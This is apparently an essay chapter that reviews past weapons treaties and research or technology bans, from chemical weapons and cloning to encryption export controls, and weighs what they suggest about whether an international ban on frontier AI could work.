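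Nuclear weapons controls extend far into the civilian nuclear industry. Inspectors visit plants to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material, and governments restrict exports of sensitive equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stricter model agreement, under which countries report more of their activities, including uranium mining, and admit inspectors to more places.

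Inspectors cover only a small part of the world's most dangerous nuclear material. SIPRI lists about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, but only 170 tonnes of the total are under international safeguards or other monitoring. The strictest rules apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers keep most of their material outside this monitoring.

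Inspection also depends on governments continuing to cooperate. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, attacked nuclear facilities in Iran in the name of non-proliferation. SIPRI reports that the attacks led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring there. Matthew Barnett thought that a lasting AI ban might require wars against countries that refused to comply. The Iranian case suggests that such a war can damage the inspection system it is meant to uphold.

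Governments have also restricted nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could detect most violations from a distance, so the agreement did not require inspectors. A 1996 treaty also prohibits underground explosions, but it has not come into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly carried out a nuclear test from 1999 to 2025.

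The test bans did restrict a civilian technology. In Project Plowshare, American engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large construction projects, such as digging harbours. But engineers can learn much the same from a peaceful explosion as from a weapons test, so the 1996 treaty prohibits both. The loss was small, since Plowshare also had problems with cost and radioactive contamination, and builders could use conventional explosives instead.

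### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits developing, producing, possessing and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. It came into force in 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

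What makes a chemical illegal is mostly the purpose for which somebody has it. Chlorine is legal for treating water, for example, but not for poisoning soldiers. Since inspectors can't see a purpose, the convention also contains three lists, which determine how closely they watch each chemical:

- **Schedule 1** contains warfare agents such as sarin and sulfur mustard, and some of the substances that chemists turn into them. They have few peaceful uses.
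- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals that industry uses in modest quantities but that could help to make a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and a starting material for sulfur mustard.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

The rules affect ordinary companies and universities. Each member must report every year on relevant chemicals and facilities, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reminded members in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the British timetable. Britain reports on the past year within 90 days of its end, using information from industry,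 academic and government organisations. This declaration covers chemicals on all three schedules and "discrete organic chemicals", a very broad class that includes many ordinary industrial products. Britain must also declare its plans for Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before each year begins, and for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to visit factories, but companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe the compromise, called managed access. Inspectors may enter any site, but its operator can lock documents in a safe or cover sensitive equipment. The chemical industry was used to government inspections, and its representatives helped write the procedures. The industry now sells $3 trillion to $4 trillion of goods a year, so the convention has evidently not prevented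 it from prospering.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated all declared stockpiles. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles in 2023. Hidden weapons have been much harder to eliminate. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016. SIPRI reports that OPCW investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

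The new Syrian government promised in 2025 to help find what remained of the country's chemical weapons programme. By April 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of 26 problems with Syria's declarations (OPCW, 2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. More than 100 places might have been part of the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

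There are also recent allegations from Sudan and Ukraine. In 2025 the OPCW confirmed that a riot-control agent was present at battlefield sites in Ukraine, and several countries asked Russia for an explanation. Police may use such agents against rioters, but the convention forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. The ban therefore allows civilian use of even some chemicals designed to incapacitate people.

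### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe write that its negotiators deliberately left out any means of verifying compliance. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory, and the negotiators saw that effective inspections would require access to a great many laboratories and companies. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and it assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

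The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove a violation, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

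The Biological Weapons Convention did not slow civilian biology much. Biologists developed a practical method for genetically modifying living organisms in 1973, the year after the convention opened for signature. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000. The convention allows research on dangerous germs for medical and other peaceful purposes, so biologists didn't have to abandon whole areas of research.

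The growth of biology also made the Biological Weapons Convention harder to enforce. An attempt to add a verification system failed in 2002. American negotiators argued that equipment with both civilian and military uses had spread almost everywhere, and biotechnology companies did not want inspectors to see their discoveries. SIPRI reports that procedural disputes kept the convention's 190 members from agreeing on any substantive measures in 2025.

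The ban on biological weapons has had some value. Biological warfare has been rare, and Sandberg thinks a strong taboo has so far helped keep the weapons from spreading. But the largest known violation went on for nearly twenty years before anyone could prove it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might even have been better than one with such poor compliance. This may be too harsh, because the United States had decided to give up its weapons anyway, and the treaty at least made it embarrassing for other countries to be caught with them.

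### Blinding lasers and hostile weather

Governments have also banned two kinds of weapon before any army had made much use of them. They banned exploding bullets in 1868. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that had not yet reached the battlefield.

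The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons leaves nearly all laser technology alone. Surgeons, manufacturers and telephone companies can use lasers as before, and so can armies. Soldiers may aim lasers at an enemy's cameras and other optical equipment, even if they blind somebody by accident. They may also use dazzlers, which temporarily impair a person's sight. American troops have used these at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, and many American warships carry them. The protocol contains no means of verification, so nobody inspects laser factories.

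The ban on blinding laser weapons seems to have held so far, though this is a modest achievement because it forbids so little. The difference between a legal dazzler and an illegal weapon can also be small. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of injuring American pilots with lasers, but an injury doesn't show what the laser was designed to do.

The United States tried to make rain during the Vietnam War by seeding clouds with particles. The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention forbids armies to make hostile changes to the weather or the rest of the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Farmers and water companies can still seed clouds, and no inspectors check on them. Sandberg notes that the wartime technique was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has yet found a militarily useful way to control the weather. The convention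 may therefore have held mainly because armies had little to gain by violating it.

Both bans are encouraging for people who want to act early, and neither has burdened civilians. But they are weak evidence about a technology that promises a large advantage, because an army has many ways to stop enemy soldiers without blinding them.

### Detecting cheating and keeping secrets

Chemical and biological weapons are both easy to hide inside a civilian industry, yet governments accepted inspections only for chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain differences like this by looking at how much information an arms control agreement reveals. It has to reveal enough for each country to catch the others cheating. But if it reveals too much, an enemy can use the information to plan an attack, or a competitor can steal industrial secrets. They argue that two properties of a technology determine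 how hard it is to meet both requirements.

The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on how different the two look, whether they are developed separately and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Warships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships because they have large guns and armour and require specialised construction. Germs are much harder to classify, since a laboratory may grow the same microbe for a vaccine or a weapon.

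The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Technologies tend to become more integrated as they get cheaper and people find more uses for them. Integration matters because inspectors may see more than they came to check. For instance, an inspector looking for armed drones in a commercial factory could learn how the company makes its batteries and which factories an enemy should bomb in a war.

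Countries need closer inspections when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, but each close inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. An agreement can survive either problem alone. If both are severe, any inspection close enough to catch cheating may reveal too much for the inspected countries to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

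| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | They are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology has few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreement is possible with close inspections, as with nuclear technology |
| **It has many uses** | Agreement is possible with limited inspections or observation from a distance, as with warships | The dead zone, as with biotechnology since 1953 |

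Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plants can supply power stations and bombs. But nuclear technology is also isolated from most other activities, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear secrets. They also saw inspections as a way to show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

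Modern biotechnology has the same detection problem, but it is not isolated. Although biological weapons have only a small role in armed forces, medicine, farming and industry all use the underlying methods. To catch a hidden weapons programme, inspectors would need access to a great many laboratories with valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, at least for agreements on its military uses.

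### How they tested the theory

Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry them, rather than picking a few convenient examples. Some technologies changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case for distinguishability and for military and civilian integration, and examined what happened when governments tried to negotiate limits. They left out components such as microprocessors because governments had little reason to negotiate limits on those. Counting the absence of agreements as support would have made the theory look better than it was.

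By their own assessment, 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, and five are neutral. The case with moderate support is modern biotechnology, where they expected no agreement but governments made one. They attribute this partly to the American misjudgement of Soviet intentions.

These results are less impressive than they seem, because the same researchers rated the technologies, judged the outcomes and decided whether the two matched. In Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix, chemical technology and modern biotechnology receive identical ratings. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. They put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it after studying how each industry responded to proposed inspections. Chemical companies had fewer new secrets to protect and were used to regulation.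 This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have derived it from the ratings alone.

Technologies that changed over time provide better evidence. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still used well-known launch sites. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without inspections, and both continued exploring space.

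Better spy satellites may also have helped. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962. Intelligence analysts could not reliably tell space rockets from missiles until the rockets had changed. Relations between the two governments had also changed, so the theory probably explains only part of the result.

Satellites became harder to regulate. In 1967 countries agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident that they could detect a violation without inspections. But by the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing spacecraft that could approach satellites to repair them but could also damage them. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban.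 The United States refused to restrict what it regarded as a civilian spacecraft, and also feared that close inspections would expose military secrets.

### When control had to widen

None of these agreements made countries give up a whole field. Civilian nuclear power, chemistry, biotechnology, lasers and space flight all continued, and several grew enormously. This is strong evidence against Kaczynski's claim that people must accept or reject modern technology as a whole. The main civilian use that countries gave up was the peaceful nuclear explosion, and there has been little demand for it since.

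But where a weapon and an ordinary product shared important inputs, effective control usually had to cover the civilians who used those inputs. Nuclear plants and chemical factories had to admit inspectors. Control also tended to expand after a failure. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to wider inspections. In 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, a group of countries began coordinating controls on exports that could help make such weapons. This is a mild version of the widening Barnett predicted, because governments regulated particular industries more closely but did not have to search private homes.

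When governments would not widen control enough, they ended up with a weak limit or none. Biological weapons are the clearest example. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where inspections are unacceptable, governments could restrict how people use a technology instead of who may possess it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this. Other countries can often tell when an army has used poison gas, but only after the damage is done. Such a limit may be tolerable for a weapon that kills hundreds of people, but it would be useless against one that could destroy civilisation.

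The weapons cases are also easier than a ban on frontier AI would be, because the forbidden products had little civilian value. A chemical company that can't sell sarin can still sell thousands of other products, while an AI company under a ban would lose the product it had invested in most. The weapons cases are easier, too, because most of these agreements could survive some cheating. Syria's chemical attacks killed many people, but the rest of the world was still better off with the Chemical Weapons Convention than without it.

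Barnett's argument depends on computing becoming much cheaper, and the nuclear record offers little evidence about that, because enriching uranium still takes specialised equipment that inspectors can look for. Biology is a closer comparison. Gene editing has made it easier to alter living things, and SIPRI warns that AI, synthetic biology and automated laboratories are making the life sciences faster and more accessible. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors, will have to decide how closely to watch these tools.

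## Past limits on research and civilian technology

Weapons treaties mostly banned products with little civilian use. Limits on research and ordinary products are a closer comparison for a ban on frontier AI, because people had to give up something they could have studied, sold or enjoyed. The most famous examples are also the oldest, and historians now doubt much of what people say about them.

### Guns, ships and printing presses

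Many people believe that Japan gave up guns for more than 200 years, and Maas's list of abandoned technologies includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms. The story comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a Dartmouth English professor. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword, and he concluded that a society can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, enjoyed the book but could not see how the story proved this conclusion.

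Japanese historians reject Perrin's claim that Japan gave up guns, as *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains. In 1588 the ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including firearms, but in practice officials cared mainly about who carried swords, because a pair of swords marked a man as a member of the warrior class. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for killing animals such as boar and deer. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. Historians outside Japan have also refuted Perrin, including Howell in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009).

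Tokugawa Japan kept guns but controlled their use fairly well. The government threatened severe punishments for villages that fought each other with weapons, and villages kept registers and decided who could be trusted with a gun. Lords and rebellious villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945, not to the Tokugawa period.

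People constantly broke China's sea bans, even though offenders risked execution. The first Ming emperor forbade private overseas trade in 1371, but official trade continued through missions that brought tribute to the emperor, and smugglers handled much of the rest. By the 1550s the bans had made criminals of so many coastal traders that smuggling had merged with large-scale piracy. The government legalised most private trade in 1567, and both smuggling and piracy declined.

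The Qing dynasty went further in 1661 and forced people to leave the coast to cut off its enemies on Taiwan. Marling (2018), reviewing a book by the historian Ronald Po, describes this as a ban on the sea itself. But the dynasty reopened trade after it took Taiwan in 1683, and Po disputes the older view that it neglected the sea. Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of the Chinese bans "highly debatable". The bans are better evidence of what happens when a government forbids a profitable trade than of a civilisation giving up ocean-going ships.

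The third story, that Ottoman sultans banned printing until 1727, is not supported by the surviving sources, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Constantinople in the sixteenth century, which a general ban would have prevented. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced the story to a rumour about two sultans that began in early modern Europe. Ottoman writers adopted the rumour in the nineteenth century, and historians repeated it in the twentieth. According to the same abstract, European scholars had been looking for a reason why the Ottomans seemed backward.

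A religious ruling did impose a narrower limit when İbrahim Müteferrika founded the first Ottoman press in 1727, allowing it to print books on some subjects but not on Islamic law or theology. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, also disputes the claim that religious scholars and calligraphers opposed printing to protect their own work. Scholars checked the press's books for mistakes, and several revived it after Müteferrika died. If no sultan banned printing, its late adoption is not evidence that a ban can hold for centuries.

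Without these three cases, few examples remain of a society deliberately giving up a civilian technology for centuries. The better-documented limits all date from the past hundred years or so, and many are still in force, so nobody knows how long those will last.

### Research pauses that ended

A moratorium is a halt that its supporters describe as temporary. In a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett divided moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. He put the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing in the second.

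Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiments with it, while other genetic research could continue. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying pieces of DNA, and the second as joining such pieces to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

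Many scientists disagreed with the request, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that everybody obeyed it. In February 1975, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They decided the work should resume under strict guidelines, so the full halt lasted well under a year.

Some researchers had worried that caution would hold back research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. He thought scientists ought "to accept some risk". Commercial interest continued despite the pause. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and the biotechnology company Genentech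 opened in 1976.

The feared disasters did not happen. Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in 30 years without any documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, agree that the fears were "greatly overstated". The moratorium ended quickly, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules that replaced it have lasted half a century. The NIH later loosened some of them and tightened others. Every institution that takes NIH money must still follow them, and private companies have followed them voluntarily.

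Barnett expected an AI pause to last a long time because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. The scientists at Asilomar had no proof of safety either, and Berg admits that they had little data. They still let the work restart, with precautions matched to each experiment's apparent risk. This was reasonable if laboratories could contain an accident and learn from it. People who fear that humanity could not recover from the first serious AI accident would find it harder to agree to restart.

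Berg thought the moratorium succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and acted before an entrenched opposition developed. He doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes, in which more money was at stake and people disagreed about basic moral questions. Berg helped organise the meeting, so he may have been inclined to think well of it, but his doubts about repeating it are convincing, since AI companies already have far more to lose from a pause than most biologists did in 1974.

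Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities. News emerged in 2011 that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals.

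The 2014 US pause on funding gain-of-function research was supposed to be narrow, but it initially affected 21 projects, including some on seasonal flu. The NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause covered only federal money, so foreign and privately funded laboratories could legally continue such work. Most other research on viruses also continued.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals. That fits Barnett's first group, but the argument over the research resumed after the COVID-19 pandemic. The government announced broader rules in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Ending a moratorium does not settle the dispute that caused it, and a later government can reimpose the halt.

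### Cloning, edited children and mirror life

News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, broke in February 1997. Governments rushed to ban human cloning, and several people promised to attempt it. A religious group called the Raëlians claimed to have produced 14 cloned babies by 2004 but did not allow independent tests. As of September 2026, nobody had cloned a person, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026).

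Law alone cannot explain this. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46 countries with formal bans on reproductive cloning, less than a quarter of the world's countries. The United States has no such federal law, although several states prohibit the practice, according to the same group's *Human Cloning*. The United Nations drafted a declaration asking its members to forbid it, but the declaration would carry no penalties, according to The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

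Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, found it curious that nobody seemed to be trying to clone a person. Scientists had known how to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, and a Chinese team had produced cloned monkeys in 2018. There were still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists and self-absorbed billionaires who might want a clone. Sandberg's explanation is that hardly anybody wants the technology.

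The ban on human cloning has probably held for a practical reason as well. The Chinese team used about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. At similar success rates, cloning a person would require many egg donors and surrogate mothers, and most of the pregnancies would likely fail. The work would be hard to keep secret, and few doctors would want to take part. Low demand and poor results may have helped the ban hold as much as its legal force did.

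Other kinds of cloning continued. Companies clone pets and livestock, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies. Medical researchers originally wanted cloned human embryos as a source of stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept. Greely explains that researchers can now make similar cells from a patient's skin, without eggs or embryos. This removed much of the medical reason for improving human cloning, so researchers lost less by not pursuing it.

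Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that future generations can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, and that two girls had been born. A third child was born some months later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Greely thought the sentence might deter other scientists, or only make them more careful about where they worked.

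The ban on heritable editing has therefore failed at least once, but it has not collapsed. It has also let most other work on gene editing continue. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, which edits a patient's own blood-forming cells and does not affect the patient's children. The line between such treatments and heritable editing is easy to understand, and a doctor can hardly cross it by accident. Commercial pressure on the ban is growing, however. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research that might eventually make embryo editing safe enough to use.

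Mirror life is the newest case and in some ways the closest to AI. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that viruses and other natural enemies might be unable to attack it. If it escaped and found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

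Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group asked laboratories not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not want to stop chemists making individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Their position is very close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, and it concerns the same danger that worried Joy, something harmful that can copy itself.

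Scientists have since disagreed about where the limit should begin. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure cells use to make proteins, could help companies manufacture mirror drugs, but it would also bring someone much closer to building a mirror cell. A ban on finished mirror bacteria would still allow people to build mirror ribosomes. Extending the ban to mirror ribosomes would close that gap but also rule out a possible way to make the drugs.

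By the end of 2026, the effort to prevent mirror life was only two years old. The scientists involved had estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so their restraint has not yet been seriously tested. Their decision shows that researchers will sometimes abandon a line of work before anyone has been hurt, although they gave up a distant goal rather than a product that was already earning money.

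### Reactors, balloons and computer code

American nuclear power stopped expanding without any formal ban. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Barnett used American nuclear power as an example of rules so strict that they work like an indefinite ban. He cited Germany as a case where a temporary halt became permanent. The country announced a three-month moratorium in 2011 and eventually closed all its reactors.

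Economic conditions, as well as regulation, slowed the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulation and public opposition also kept plants expensive, as Korzekwa argued.

Existing nuclear plants kept running, hospitals still used radioactive materials, and the navy still built nuclear submarines. Heninger stressed that the rest of the economy grew. Some of the harm was hidden, because power companies burned coal and gas where they might have used uranium, and the people harmed by the smoke did not know that a reactor could have spared them.

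Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents have stopped several small outdoor experiments, though usually no law prohibited them. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon, partly because of a dispute over patents. Harvard researchers wanted to test a balloon in Sweden in 2021. The first flight would not have released particles, but environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected. Harvard gave up the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, also stopped an experiment that sprayed sea salt into the air from an old aircraft carrier.

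Computer modelling of geoengineering continued while outdoor experiments were limited, but the limit was only partly effective. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico containing a little sulphur dioxide, without asking permission. The Mexican government said it would prohibit such experiments, so the company launched more balloons in the United States. A tiny company that wants publicity is much harder to stop than a university that cares about its reputation. In 2025 a British government agency began funding research that included small outdoor tests.

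The American attempt to restrict encryption failed more completely. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, because officials worried about crime and national security. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez used idle computers to find one in about eight days by trying possible values. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many, so searching for it this way would be hopeless. Foreign customers therefore had an obvious reason to want 128-bit encryption.

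Despite American export controls, people abroad could easily get strong encryption. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free in 1991, and people soon copied it abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters also published the program's code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed books, and people overseas scanned the pages into computers. Sandberg attributes the failure of the controls to how easily code can travel and to the growth of online trade. American software companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

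The controls still did some damage. Many programs had to support weak keys for foreign users, and programmers often left this feature in place after the law changed. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys, so a limit meant only for foreigners was still making Americans less secure 15 years after it ended.

### Testing Sandberg's conditions

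Sandberg reviewed many past bans and suggested three conditions under which they can work: the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or its use is obvious; few people want it; and a single authority decides and enforces the rules. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to, and when many parties are involved.

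| Limit | Large or visible? | Few people want it? | One authority? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No | No | Held for the few months intended |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | No | Mostly | Yes, for federal money | Held for three years, then returned |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | No known violation |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Partly | No | Three known children |
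| US nuclear power | Yes | No at first, more so later | Yes | Very few new plants for decades |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Partly | Mostly | No | Some tests stopped, others went ahead |
| Encryption exports | No | No | Only within the United States | Failed within about ten years |

Nuclear power and encryption fit the conditions well. Nobody could build a reactor in secret, and one federal agency could refuse to license one. Encryption was harder to restrict because anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program, millions of people had a use for it, and American officials had no power over foreign programmers.

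The recombinant DNA moratorium held even though the experiments needed only ordinary laboratories, many biologists wanted to do them, and Berg's group had no legal power over anyone. One reason, which Sandberg gives elsewhere in the same chapter, is that researchers and businesses are easier to restrain than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work openly and depend on public money and their colleagues' respect. The biologists also expected to resume soon, and people accept a limit of eight months more readily than one of ten years.

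Geoengineering raises a problem with the third condition. No single authority controls the atmosphere, yet experiments have been easy to block because a university committee, a city council or a national government could each refuse. Having many decision-makers strengthens a ban when each of them can stop the work. It would mostly weaken an international ban on frontier AI, because one willing country with enough chips could host a project that all the others had refused.

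Sandberg's other examples suggest that an authority can sometimes create the bottleneck it needs. In 2006 the United States barred banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get around the ban, but it prevented a large online gambling industry aimed at Americans from developing. The government could regulate a much smaller number of banks instead of watching every computer.

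A restriction with a badly chosen target can fail at its main purpose while impeding useful research. Governments have spent decades trying to suppress recreational drugs, but people still make and use them widely. Sandberg notes that the bans did drastically reduce scientific research on the drugs, because scientists obeyed the law even though smugglers didn't. This also affected medicine. An AI law might have a similar result if honest laboratories followed it and secret ones evaded it.

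Restricting funding has had weaker effects. In 1996 Congress forbade federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, which cut off most federal support for embryonic stem cell research. Private donors continued to pay for the work, and some states funded it to keep researchers from leaving. Withholding government money can slow a field that gets most of its funding from the government, but it has much less effect on a field that investors are eager to support, such as AI.

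These conditions are a useful guide, though the evidence for them is weaker than it may appear from the table. Sandberg drew them from a list of cases that already included cloning and encryption, so those two would be expected to fit. Demand is also hard to measure separately from the ban, for both cloning and nuclear power. More people might want clones if doctors had spent 20 years improving the procedure.

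Frontier AI currently meets one condition, because its data centres are large and visible. But a great many people want it, and no authority governs every country that could build it. None of the limits in the table had to hold for long under these circumstances.

### What the record leaves out

Most lists of past bans are collections of interesting stories, some of them included because they are appealing. Enomoto suspects that readers in 1979 liked Perrin's account of Japan because they dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Supporters of gun control later cited it as an encouraging precedent, and an opponent cited it as a warning that disarmament requires a dictatorship. The story suited both sides, so neither had much reason to check it.

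The success rate of past bans also depends on what counts as a ban. The US Congress has considered many bills to outlaw phonographs and video recorders, usually with support from the music or film industry. Sandberg reports that these bills either failed or led only to taxes on blank tapes and discs. Counting every attempted restriction therefore gives a much higher failure rate than counting only the limits that governments adopted and enforced. Neither rate gives the chance that a serious international ban on AI would work, because most of the attempts were neither serious nor international.

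Secret violations would make the record of restraint look better than it is. Western governments took almost 20 years to confirm the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a private clinic would find it far easier to hide one cloned child. The forgotten cases of restraint that Maas described make the record look worse than it is.

The historical record can include only those failures of technology bans that civilisation survived. Sandberg concluded that "none of the bans have been watertight". An imperfect ban was tolerable for gene editing, where the known violation affected three children, but it might not be for mirror bacteria or for an AI system that escaped human control.

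### Delay and prevention

The ban on cloning people has never failed, but that may be because it has faced a serious test for only about 13 years. Scientists have known how to clone human embryos only since 2013. If somebody had a 5% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of getting through 13 years without a clone would be 0.95¹³, or about 51%, while the chance of getting through 50 years would be only about 8%. Thirteen years is too short to tell whether the yearly risk is that high or close to zero.

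Most of the limits in this history delayed what they restricted but did not prevent it. Delay can still be useful if people use the time. The biologists at Asilomar used a delay of a few months to agree on safety rules, and American officials used the gain-of-function pause to set up a review process. The encryption controls gave the government at most several years of easier eavesdropping and left behind less secure software.

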